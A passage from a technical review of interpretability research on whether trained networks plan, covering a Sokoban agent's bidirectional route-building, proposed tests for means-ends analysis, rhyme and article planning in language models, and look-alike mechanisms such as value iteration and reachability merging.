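The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious deadlock. It is the closest match to the results for the channel edits, where any alternative action also counts as a success.

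A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it can be used to control the network. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits based on the next-box probe rarely work. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this happens because probes give weight to the path channels and to channels that merely correlate with them. They conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one.

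That conclusion is too strong for boxes, where channel edits succeeded 86.3% of the time and probe edits 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The probe edits were also tested on hard levels, and the channel edits probably on medium-difficulty ones. The gap is large for the agent's own movement, but even the channel edits gave only moderate control there. The researchers attribute this to the agent channels mattering only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

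This may also explain why Bush and colleagues could steer the agent's route so easily. In their levels, the agent was choosing which way to walk before it reached any box. They also repeated their edits throughout the game and used levels much simpler than the hard ones.

Editing the channels that hold the agent's next move worked up to 99.7% of the time. These channels feed the output almost directly, so this result provides little evidence about planning.

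### Extending a route from both ends

The evidence for direction comes mainly from the weights. A kernel is a 3 × 3 grid of weights that determines how activity in one channel affects nearby squares in another. Suppose a box will be pushed right from square 3 to square 4. A forward kernel uses the activity at square 3 to raise the "box right" activity at square 4, as if the box would keep going. A backward kernel raises it at square 2, as if the box had arrived from there. Other kernels handle turns, for example by raising "box down" at square 4.

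The kernels that read the board start these segments. They activate squares next to a box in the direction leading away from it, and squares next to a target in the direction leading towards it. Negative activity at targets, boxes and walls then keeps the segments from growing too far.

In a simplified example, a corridor has a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. The box has to be pushed right from each of squares 1 to 6.

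| Round | Squares reached from the box | Squares reached from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

The route is complete after two rounds, whereas growing it only from the box would take five. The real network can cover several squares per move because it has several layers and many channels for each direction. On one 20 × 20 level, activity spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within four moves.

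This is better evidence than example boards, because the same weights apply to every level and the forward and backward patterns are both visible in them. But the clear patterns that Taufeeque and colleagues report are averages over many kernels. Many of the individual kernels that link "box down" channels to each other have the expected pattern, but most do not. The researchers say most of the exceptions are the same pattern shifted, or with a square or two added.

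The researchers also tested the account by strengthening weights. The original network solves a certain zigzag level only up to 15 × 15, because the activity fades as the route gets longer. Multiplying all the recurrent weights of a certain kind by 1.2 let it solve versions up to 25 × 25. This confirms that the plan fades with distance, but it is weaker evidence for the role of the extension kernels, because the scaled weights were not limited to the path channels' kernels, and scaling only those worked less well.

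### Dead ends and competing routes

The extension kernels also remove bad routes. They spread negative as well as positive activity, so an obstacle at one end of a segment can weaken the whole segment.

In one puzzle level, the segment growing back from the target could go straight up or turn. Kernels for straight movement have larger weights, so the segment went up, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative activity from the second wall then spread back along the segment to the point where it had gone straight. The alternative turn became active there, and the new segment joined the one growing from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to connect the two segments through the wall.

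They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, at moments when a square in a plan had lost more than half its activity just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They selected cases that already looked like pruning, so the figures show that negative activity usually causes the loss in such cases, but they don't measure how often the network prunes.

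The figure may be lower for short-term channels because they also use negative activity to choose between routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest stays active. On a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but within two moves one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

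### How close is this to bidirectional search?

The network has parts that correspond to the textbook algorithm, but they work differently.

| Textbook bidirectional search | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|
| expands one node at a time, in order of priority | extends all segments at once, straight ahead more strongly than around corners |
| checks whether the two frontiers share a state | segments from the two ends join up into one chain, with no separate check found |
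| continues until no shorter route is possible | the route that connects first suppresses the others |

The lack of an ordered frontier is unsurprising, since the layers update every square at once. The lack of a test for whether the two segments have met matters more. The kernels extend each segment using only local information, and the chain is complete when the arrows line up. The segments do affect each other once they touch, because activity can spread from one into the other.

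To find out which route the network chooses, Taufeeque and colleagues set its initial activity on one level to contain two partial routes. The complete routes had lengths 13 and 7, and each partial route was two squares short of connecting. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. So the network seems to prefer the route that connects first, or the one that connects more strongly if they tie, and length seems to matter only because short routes usually connect sooner. This is like stopping a bidirectional search at the first meeting, but without a level-by-level search's guarantee of a shortest route, because straight segments spread more strongly than turns.

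Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 probe study counted a network as searching only if it generated several plans, evaluated them and chose the best, and concluded with low confidence that this network doesn't. The researchers had found no measure of each plan's value and no sign of several plans held at once, and the benefit of extra thinking time was unrelated to how many nodes A* expands on a level. The later paper did find competing routes active at the same time, and a mechanism for choosing between them. An earlier version of that paper had "learned search" in its title, but the current abstract describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". The second description is safer because path strength resembles a value only in some respects.

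### A route for one box, or a whole position?

Full goal regression in Sokoban would have to track more than the box's position. Regressing "box on square 7" through a push to the right requires the box to be on square 6, the agent on square 5, and square 7 free. Regressing through another push requires the box to be on square 5, the agent on square 4, and squares 6 and 7 free. With four boxes, the subgoals would also need to include the required positions of the other three.

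The backward kernels go from "a box leaves square 6 to the right" to "a box leaves square 5 to the right" without recording where the agent has to stand. Other kernels copy the box's route into the agent channels, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. The agent channels' own extension kernels then find a way for the agent to reach the box.

The levels without an agent support this reading, because box routes formed in them anyway. So do several examples from Bush and colleagues in which the first route runs through a corridor where the agent can't get behind the box. A full regression would not have produced that step. A few ticks or moves later, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked, so information about the agent does eventually reach the box plan, though the box-extension kernels alone don't explain how.

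The other boxes also have some influence. In some examples, two boxes are initially assigned the same target, and then one is reassigned. But there is no sign that the network works backward through joint positions of all the boxes. An 8 × 8 board without inner walls allows about 38 million placements of four boxes and an agent, but only 256 combinations of a square and a direction. Planning each box's route separately therefore takes far less computation, but it leaves out the order in which the boxes have to move.

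The network sometimes pushes one box for a few moves, then another, then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain when it switches. Small changes, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason.

The network therefore chains backward along one box's route. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels but only 42.8% of hard ones. That gap would fit a planner that handles routes better than ordering, but it can't confirm this, because the hard set consists of levels that earlier networks of the same design failed to solve.

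### Repeating the experiments

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis on four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels with an automatic method, which agreed only moderately with their manual labels on the original network (an F1 score of 73.7%). All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels and both forward and backward kernels, and most showed mutual suppression. Growth from both ends is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. This growth could still result from the design, since a network that passes information between neighbouring squares is well suited to growing routes outward. The researchers note that transformers and other designs might learn something different.

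Du and Chung (2026) attempted a replication using AI agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave groups of six agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' question of whether such a network forms internal plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. The agents had no internet access and did not receive the original findings. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings on the researchers' list, doing better on the probing results than on plan formation or interventions.

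The agents did not recover the finding that the network plans from both ends. This isn't evidence against the finding, because the agents had trouble getting from a successful probe to an explanation of how the network builds its plans. The results they did recover are also less independent than they look, because Stephen Chung is an author of both papers and the 2025 paper may have been in the training data of the language models behind the agents.

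## Testing for differences and subgoals, including in language models

Means-ends analysis is the least tested of the three templates. No published study appears to have searched a trained network for a comparison between state and goal, then checked whether the network's actions depend on it. Recent papers that discuss the method, such as *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), treat it as a general account of how people and machines solve problems. The nearest evidence comes from studies of whether a word that a language model will write later affects the words before it.

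A full test would have to cover finding a difference, choosing an action that removes it, and repeating the process for that action's unmet preconditions.

### Matching the difference

The lamp test described earlier swaps activations between two problems that have the same difference but different states and goals. A version with the key and the door can also separate a code for the difference from codes for the next move, the goal or the state. In the problems below, the door can be open at the start.

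| Problem | State | Goal | Missing fact | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch, door locked | in-A, key-in-B | have-key | have-key | go A to B |
| fetch, door open | in-A, key-in-B, open | have-key, open | have-key | go A to B |
| fetch from inside B | in-B, key-in-B | have-key | have-key | take key |
| enter C | in-A, key-in-B, open | in-C | in-C | enter |
| visit B | in-A, key-in-B, open | in-B | in-B | go A to B |
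| unlock | in-A, have-key | have-key, open | open | unlock |

"Fetch, door locked" and "fetch, door open" have different states and goals, but in each the only difference between state and goal is the missing key. When the goal includes the open door, goal regression includes it in every subgoal, giving {in-B, key-in-B, open} and then {in-A, key-in-B, open}. If a researcher moves these subgoals into the problem with the locked door, the start state satisfies neither. Regressing further doesn't help, because the robot cannot open the door while the key is still in B. A network using regression should therefore fail to produce a plan, while one using means-ends analysis should plan as before. The opposite swap is uninformative, since it only removes a condition that the open door already satisfies.

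"Enter C" is the contrast because it has the same state as "fetch, door open" but a different goal. Moving its difference into the fetch problem should make the robot go through the door. Without a pair like this, a tester could not rule out that a swap had no effect because it missed the activations that matter.

The match between the two fetch problems could also have another cause, such as their shared first move. The other problems help to rule this out.

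| If the activations encode | These problems should match |
|---|---|
| the missing fact | all three fetch problems |
| the next move | "fetch, door locked", "fetch, door open" and "visit B" |
| the goal | "fetch, door locked" with "fetch from inside B"; "fetch, door open" with "unlock" |
| the state | "fetch, door open", "enter C" and "visit B" |

Researchers can also check this by swapping activations between cases. If they move the relevant activations from "fetch from inside B" into "fetch, door locked", the robot should still go to B if those activations encode the missing fact, whereas it would try to take the key from the wrong room if they encode the next move. "Fetch, door open" and "unlock" have the same goal, so swapping a stored copy of the goal between them should not change what the robot does. Moving the missing fact have-key into "unlock" should stop the robot from unlocking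 the door.

A network's full activations never match across these problems, because they also contain copies of the state and the goal. The researcher has to find the candidate part of the activations using one set of problems and run the swaps on another.

### Choosing an action and repeating the process

To test whether a network chooses an action to remove a difference, a researcher needs a difference that two actions can remove. Suppose a button in room B also opens the door. From the original start state, the robot should now go to B, press the button, return and enter C, without taking the key. In a second version, the button is broken, so the robot needs the key. The fact open is missing in both versions, but the robot should achieve it with different actions. Moving the choice of unlock from the broken-button version into the working-button version should make have-key a subgoal,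 and the robot should pick up a key it doesn't need.

If a network finds subgoals recursively, each subgoal should depend on the one that led to it. In the original problem, in-B is needed for have-key, which is needed for open. Erasing open from the activations should therefore remove both of the others, while erasing have-key should remove in-B but leave open. A network that has stored the three facts as a fixed list would not show this pattern. Another test is to lock the key in a box that needs its own key, and to keep adding boxes until the chain is longer than any in training.

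### When the subgoal is also the next event

Have-key is missing in all three fetch problems, but getting the key is also the next step in all three. A probe that finds have-key could therefore be detecting a prediction of that step, which a forward search or a stored rule could also produce.

To distinguish a code for future events from a code for missing facts, the researcher needs an event that happens without being a subgoal. Suppose the robot picks up the key automatically whenever it enters B. In "visit B" it will then have the key one move later, although its goal doesn't include having a key. A code for future events should now group "visit B" with the fetch problems, while a code for missing facts should not. The researcher can also take the key away while the robot is walking to B, so that have-key is still an unmet precondition but is no longer about to become true.

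The grid worlds that Arghal and colleagues gave a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, already have automatic pickup. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. This behaviour is consistent with means-ends analysis, but the model also went for keys it didn't need. In grids without a door, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. If the model represents the key as a target, the cause could therefore be a learned association with keys rather than an unmet precondition. Arghal and colleagues tested only behaviour in these grids, so it remains unknown whether the activations contain have-key as a subgoal.

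### Words that make room for later words

Words have preconditions too. For example, "accountant" needs "an" rather than "a" before it. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, described earlier, in effect requires a planned word to bring about its own preconditions.

One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of people and things, such as someone who handles financial records. The right article was "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest passed 80% on the "an" cases. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a".

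In a second task, the models finished sentences about animals leaving, where the verb depends on how many remain. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when one animal was left. Smaller ones mostly wrote "are" and then the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog", so they could compute the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

To find the planned words in the activations, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's computation as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They selected the features that were active just before the article and that promoted the planned word. Setting these to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had gotten right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had gotten wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did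 not help. Neither intervention had much effect on "a", probably because the planned word matters only for overriding the model's usual choice of "a".

Hanna and Ameisen found that a feature for "accountant" promotes "an" mostly through intermediate features that promote the article, rather than directly because the two words often occur together. When they froze all the other features, most of the effect disappeared. But when they boosted planning features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the planned word and seldom put an article before it. This suggests that planning a word helps a model choose the right article where the sentence already calls for one, but doesn't lead it to construct a sentence that the word fits.

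The result also varied by language. With Spanish articles, no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the interventions had little effect. In Chinese, a counted noun needs a measure word before it, and the right one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten such sentences. This changed the measure word as intended in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

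### Do rhymes shape the line before them?

Rhyming couplets are a harder case because the model has to prepare for the rhyme over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. To test whether those changes made the new rhyme more likely, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then had the steered model fill it in again. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. They concluded that the models plan forward to a rhyme but show little sign of preparing the line for it.

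Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, came to a different conclusion and call implicit planning universal. They took the average activations for first lines that end in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token. In 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, doing this at the last word of the first line shifted the rhyme. They then deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model supply that word again. The new word came from the intended rhyme family more often than chance in every model, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. In a separate question task, steering towards a noun also changed how often the models wrote "a" or "an" before it.

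The two studies disagree partly because they measured planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and continued to steer, so the injected rhyme may have determined the last word whatever the rest of the line contained. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive to what the second line contributes. In the tests on articles, the share of "an" can shift even if the model doesn't choose the correct article. Hanna and Ameisen also found planning features in models that usually failed, so the two studies agree that smaller models have some of the mechanisms for planning.

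However, the steering vectors are less specific than the transcoder features. A vector computed from two groups of questions contains everything that differs between the groups. If the answer is "eye" in one group and "heart" in the other, the vector may contain the preference for "an" or "a" as well as the noun. It could then change the article without the noun influencing it.

### Where is the planned word?

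In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it represents candidate rhymes at the newline between the two lines. They found that changing these representations at the newline, but not at other tokens, redirects the second line. Attempts to find the same thing in open models have mostly failed.

| Study | Models | Effect of changing the newline |
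|---|---|---|
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | large only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |

When *Where's the Plan?* patched every layer at the newline, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 67% of runs, while none of the other 13 models did so in more than 7%. Patching the last word of the first line caused the switch in 75% to 85% of runs in the largest model of each family. Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 runs per pair. Five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the newline accounted for most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B. Control patches at the last word with zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence had almost no effect.

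The two studies largely agree about the newline but disagree about the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues count the effect of changing activations there as evidence of a plan. But the second line has to rhyme with that word, so changing its activations may be much like changing the word in the prompt. *Where's the Plan?* interprets the same effect as the model using the rhyme word while it writes. On that reading, the model has to satisfy a constraint but need not have already chosen a word that satisfies it. The test in which Maar and colleagues have the model refill the last word of the second line is better evidence of planning than the location of the effect, because it measures whether the rest of the line has adapted.

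Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, studied two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, injecting a feature for "around" at the last token of the prompt raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, while injecting it at any other token had no effect. An early version of the paper called the last token the planning site. A correction in July 2026 renamed it the commitment site and added that the newline has no causal effect in these models. The model writes the rhyme immediately after this token, so the experiment cannot test whether the model adapts the words leading up to a planned word.

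*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also found that the newline had no effect on the rhyme in the open models it tested. This may not be independent confirmation, because Jacopin's correction mentions similar experiments for a separate paper.

Jacopin also tried six simpler methods on Gemma 2 2B, including steering with average differences, and none redirected the rhyme. Maar and colleagues succeeded with that kind of steering in models of similar size. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has shown that it does.

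### Decoding a whole route

A planned word is a single end point, but Arghal and colleagues used the decoder described earlier to try to decode a sequence of ten moves from GPT-OSS-20B's activations on a grid navigation task. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning, and again at the end of its reasoning, just before its first move. A prediction counted as correct for the first N moves only if all N matched the moves the model then made.

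The best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Activations after reasoning gave better results for sequences of up to four moves. From five moves on, activations before reasoning gave better results, with 7.3% of sequences correct at five moves, 5.0% at six and 3.8% at seven. Random guessing would get about 0.1% (0.25⁵) of five-move sequences right.

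That baseline is too easy to beat, because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction for several squares. If each move repeated the previous one 65% of the time, a decoder that could read only the first move and repeated it throughout would get 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or 7.4%, of the five-move sequences right. A fairer baseline would use the best prediction from the first move alone, or from the direction of the goal.

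The improvement for the first move is also unsurprising, because the model may have stated that move in its written reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the information in the activations from the layout of the grid towards the next action. As evidence, they report that the accuracy of their probes for what occupies each square fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning.

They also ran a preliminary test of whether the model uses this information, by patching in activations from grids in which the agent or the goal had moved. The model's choice of action changed only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the action. Patching single layers at the tokens where they had trained their probes had no effect. The decoded routes are therefore evidence that the activations contain information about future moves,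 but not that the model follows a plan. The routes also list moves without the conditions each move needs, so they provide no evidence about subgoals.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in short stories. Probes could predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers of Llama-3 8B. But replacing the activations at the same position with those from another story made the model produce that story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

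### Which parts have any support

The closest experiment to a subgoal swap is in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026). It identifies 250 attention heads, called goal heads, that read the task description and pass on what to do next. Replacing what these heads look for with the equivalent from another run transferred that run's progress through its task. Replacing what they read from the task description made the model carry out the other run's next subgoal about 94% of the time, even when the two runs used different programming languages.

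This is good evidence that the model uses a represented subgoal. Its separate activations for progress and task also provide the two inputs it would need to compare its state with its goal. But the heads may only be looking up the next item in the description, which requires no search for unmet preconditions. To test for that search, the description would have to leave out the subgoal, as the robot's goal of reaching room C leaves out the key.

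No experiment has tested whether a network represents the difference between state and goal. The experiments on articles and verbs give a little support for the choice of an action, because a planned word affects the choice of the word before it. There is no support for recursion. In all of these experiments the end point affects the words that lead up to it, but nobody has shown that those words become goals with preconditions of their own.

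Hanna and Ameisen also report that the models handle articles and couplets with different mechanisms, and suggest that a model learns each kind of planning separately, depending on how much that kind reduces training errors. Means-ends analysis, by contrast, uses the same procedure for every difference. Even the evidence that the models choose actions as means-ends analysis does may therefore reflect a collection of learned habits, each for one kind of word.

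## Mechanisms that resemble these planners but are not

The tests so far check whether a network's activations fit one of the three templates. Other computations can fit a template equally well on the problems researchers usually test, so each of these computations needs its own test.

### Values that spread out from the goal

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from there onward if it acts as well as possible. Value iteration starts with a guess for every state, usually 0, and repeats a step called the Bellman update. In the notation of *Memory Augmented Control Networks* (2017), with the sum running over all next states s′, the update is

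Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′)]

Vₖ(s) is the value of state s after k rounds, r(s, a) is the reward for action a in that state, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. If every action has one predictable result, the sum is the current value of the state the action leads to.

An agent in a corridor of five cells can step left or right. Stepping into cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

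| Round | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cells reached by a backward breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5, 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 5, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

A cell d steps from the goal first gets a value above 0 in round d, which is also when the backward search reaches it. Its value is 0.9ᵈ⁻¹, so ranking the cells from highest to lowest value gives the order in which the backward search reaches them.

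When all steps cost the same, Dijkstra's algorithm, which expands the lowest-cost state first, can process all states at the same distance together, so a search from the goal moves outward as a wave (*Wavefront propagation algorithms*, a textbook section, gives the details). LaValle (2020) derives a similar wave from value iteration, in which the cost of reaching the goal from the states on the wave rises by one each round. If cells near the goal become decodable first, either process could be responsible.

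*Value Iteration Networks* (2016) describes how a network can carry out value iteration. Each round is a convolution with one channel per action, followed by taking the maximum over the actions, and repeating the layer K times gives K rounds. The Sokoban network also uses convolutions, which apply the same operation to each patch of the input, and its path channels, with one set for each direction, could be mistaken for these action channels. The best evidence against that reading is that the Sokoban network's routes also grow forward from the boxes, whereas values spread only from rewards.

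Value iteration and goal regression both pass information backward from the goal, but value iteration updates one state at a time, while goal regression covers a whole region of states at once. Dietterich and Flann (1997), in *Explanation-Based Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, drew this distinction between reinforcement learning, which usually works one state at a time, and explanation-based learning, in which a program works out why a solution succeeded and keeps the conditions that made it succeed. Explanation-based learning covers a region because it computes weakest preconditions, as goal regression does. In the robot's world, regression has one subgoal, {in-A, open}, for a situation in which value iteration has 1,024 separate numbers, one for each setting of the lamps.

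The corridor can't reveal this difference because "in cell 4" describes the state completely, and a backward search that records each cell's distance from the goal stores one number per cell, as value iteration does. The test needs a goal that leaves some facts open. For example, a researcher could use problems with one setting of the lamps to find the activations that represent being in A with the door open, then erase the same activations in problems with other settings. If the network holds a separate number for each state, the erasure should do no harm in those problems. If it holds {in-A, open}, the robot should lose its way every time. Some training goals have to mention a lamp, or the network could learn one number shared by all the settings.

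A method that uses partial descriptions can still use numbers, however. Dietterich and Flann also developed region-based dynamic programming, which attaches values to whole regions, and tested it on chess endgames and mazes. Adding a second, smaller reward can show whether a network uses numbers. Suppose that stepping into cell 1 also ends the game, with a reward of 0.5. In rounds 1 and 2, the best move from cell 2 is left, worth 0.5. In round 3 it becomes right, worth 0.81. A backward search that only counts steps marks cell 2 as one step from a goal in round 1 and never revises that.

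### Reachability sets that merge

The networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* merge sets of connected nodes at every layer. If each node starts with its direct neighbours and the reach doubles at each layer, six layers span 2⁶ = 64 edges, compared with 6 when following one edge per layer.

This can look like backward or bidirectional search. The goal's token may hold a growing set of predecessors, as in backward search, while the start's token holds a growing set of successors, so a researcher who looked only at these two tokens would see two frontiers approaching each other. But every other node has a set too, and neither the start nor the goal has a special role in building them.

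To distinguish merging from a search, the researcher can examine nodes that are irrelevant to the question, then change the start and goal while keeping the graph the same. Merged sets at those nodes should not change, whereas a search from the goal should not build them at all.

The attention tracing described earlier shows that merging is enough to connect the path to the answer on almost all of the 2,000 test graphs. It can't rule out other contributions, and *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* says that other algorithms or heuristics may run alongside merging on some inputs.

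Later work supports the general idea but not any single rate of growth.

| How the network extends its reach | Edges spanned by 3 layers | Edges spanned by 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| one edge per layer | 3 | 6 |
| sets that double | 8 | 64 |
| sets that triple (Ye and colleagues) | 27 | 729 |
| look-ahead before each move (*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*) | 2 | 9 |

Each layer of a simplified transformer can triple the distance that a node's set covers, because each node can find every node whose set overlaps its own and copy that node's set. If each set covers r steps, two nodes with overlapping sets are at most 2r steps apart, and the copied set adds another r. Ye and colleagues proved that every such network with L layers and no negative weights fails on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1. When they trained networks with two and three layers, accuracy stayed at 99% or more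 only for pairs of nodes within 9 and 27 steps of each other, respectively, as predicted. The networks received only the graph, without a start or goal, so this computation has no direction.

The last row of the table shows how much reach a network can lose to other work. Its construction uses two of six layers to set up the sets and a final one to choose a move, which leaves three for doubling. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but the paper's training results cover only a two-layer network that doesn't look ahead.

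*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses a different method and also reports merging as a core mechanism in several graph tasks. Its evidence for reachability sets is weaker because its path-finding example has only two edges, too few to distinguish merged sets from two successive lookups.

A network may also answer reachability questions without expanding any nodes. In a grid whose edges all lead right or up, one node can reach another exactly when neither coordinate has to decrease. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) points out that a network that has learned suitable coordinates for a fixed grid only has to compare the two nodes' coordinates. Testing on new graphs with randomly named nodes rules out this shortcut.

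### Following pointers when there is nothing to choose

When the graph is a tree or a star, a network can trace parents back from the goal without choosing between predecessors. Its activations will show steps near the goal first, and swapping a step between graphs will have the effect goal regression predicts. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as planning.

The argument for calling these backward lookups planning is that the first move depends on the goal. Frydenlund argues that choosing the first node on a star graph requires planning because the network has to rebuild the arm from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues also stress that their tree network has to take several reasoning steps before it writes a single token. The network has real alternatives at the root, and working backward determines which one to take. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step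 Reasoning via Gradient Descent* explains that a network has to solve the backward task first because a parent can have several children. A classical planner working backward through the same tree would do the same lookups, and it would still be a planner even though the problem is easy.

The case against counting this as search is that it lacks the hard part, which *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* says is largely unnecessary in trees. In other directed graphs, a search can meet cycles and dead ends, so it has to remember where it has been and decide when to turn back. Following parents in a tree requires neither. Even Bachmann and Nagarajan, who designed the star task as a minimal test of looking ahead, call tracing the path back from the goal a "straightforward" solution. The alternative they describe, examining every arm and choosing the one that ends at the goal, is closer to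 search.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It classes earlier results as retrieving, connecting or writing out paths in a given graph, and contrasts them with exploring an unknown graph by acting in it. This distinction is useful for agents, but the standard would also exclude classical planners, which have full knowledge of their world.

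The two sides are mostly using different words for different abilities. These networks plan, in the sense of working out later steps before taking the first, but the experiments haven't shown them considering alternatives and rejecting some, as search would require. "Backward chaining" describes what the networks do without settling the dispute.

To test for search, a researcher can train the network on graphs in which some nodes have a second parent that doesn't lead back to the start. If such nodes appeared only at test time, the network could fail just because it had never seen them. If the network searches backward, both parents should appear in the activations, and the useless one should lose its influence on the answer in a later layer. If the useless parent never appears, the network may be choosing the right one by some shortcut, or computing connections from elsewhere in the graph.

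### Assumptions carried over from serial programs

Unlike textbook planners, which take one step at a time and can run for as long as they need, a trained network does many computations in parallel and has to stop after a limited number of steps.

| Serial planner | Fixed-depth parallel network |
|---|---|
| expands one node at a time | updates many nodes, or the whole answer, together |
| continues until it finds a plan | stops after a set number of layers or ticks |
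| stores exact sets | stores numbers that can fade or blend |
| finds a plan whenever one exists | succeeds on a range of problems |
| can guarantee a shortest plan | returns whatever its learned rules favour |

These differences can mislead researchers. If they don't find a queue, they might conclude that the network doesn't search, and if they find one part of an algorithm, they might assume the network has the rest, including the guarantees.

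*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) describes a recurrent network that solves mazes by working on the whole answer at once, producing a complete output after every iteration. In one maze, the fourth output showed two routes leading from one of the marked squares. Later iterations strengthened the correct route and weakened the rest, and the seventh output was fully correct. By the ninth, a few squares were wrong again. The network held more than one candidate route but had no ordered frontier. It also kept changing its answer after finding the right one, whereas a serial planner would have stopped.

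Fixed depth also leads networks to combine mechanisms. For example, the tree network climbs from the goal on short paths. On longer paths, it also uses chains computed in spare positions and a rule of thumb about leaves. Averaging over all path lengths would hide this change.

Ye and colleagues show that training can leave a simplified transformer with both an exact method for combining connections and a rule that links nodes with many edges. The training graphs determine which one grows stronger. They found the same effect in standard transformers. Two-layer networks were almost perfect on new random graphs of 20 nodes but nearly always failed on graphs made of two separate chains of ten, even though the longest distance in those chains is nine steps, which two layers of the simplified design can handle. Training only on graphs whose distances the network could handle improved performance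 on unfamiliar graphs.

A depth-first search has to track which nodes it has visited. A graph with N nodes has 2ᴺ possible sets of visited nodes, so telling them apart takes at least N bits, and a network of fixed size can't store the exact set once the graph is large enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* represents sets with numbers, and only whether each number is zero matters. That distinction isn't guaranteed to hold in a trained network, where small numbers can get lost among larger ones.

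The same construction shows how a network can look ahead without finding the shortest path. Before each move, it checks which unvisited children can reach the goal within its horizon and takes the one with the lowest label. Suppose the children are nodes 3 and 7, with the goal eight steps from node 3 and one step from node 7. A six-layer version finds that both can reach the goal and moves to node 3, so its route takes at least nine steps instead of two.

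To avoid these mistakes, researchers should run each intervention separately for each problem size and report the size at which it stops working. They should also test on families of problems on which likely rules of thumb fail, such as the two chains, because a high score on random problems is not evidence that the method always finds a plan.

### Backward steps that leave out other objects

Full goal regression keeps every required fact and rejects any action that would delete one. A simpler backward step follows one object or fact and ignores the others. The two give the same answer on many problems, including the robot's original problem, where no achieved fact needs protecting.

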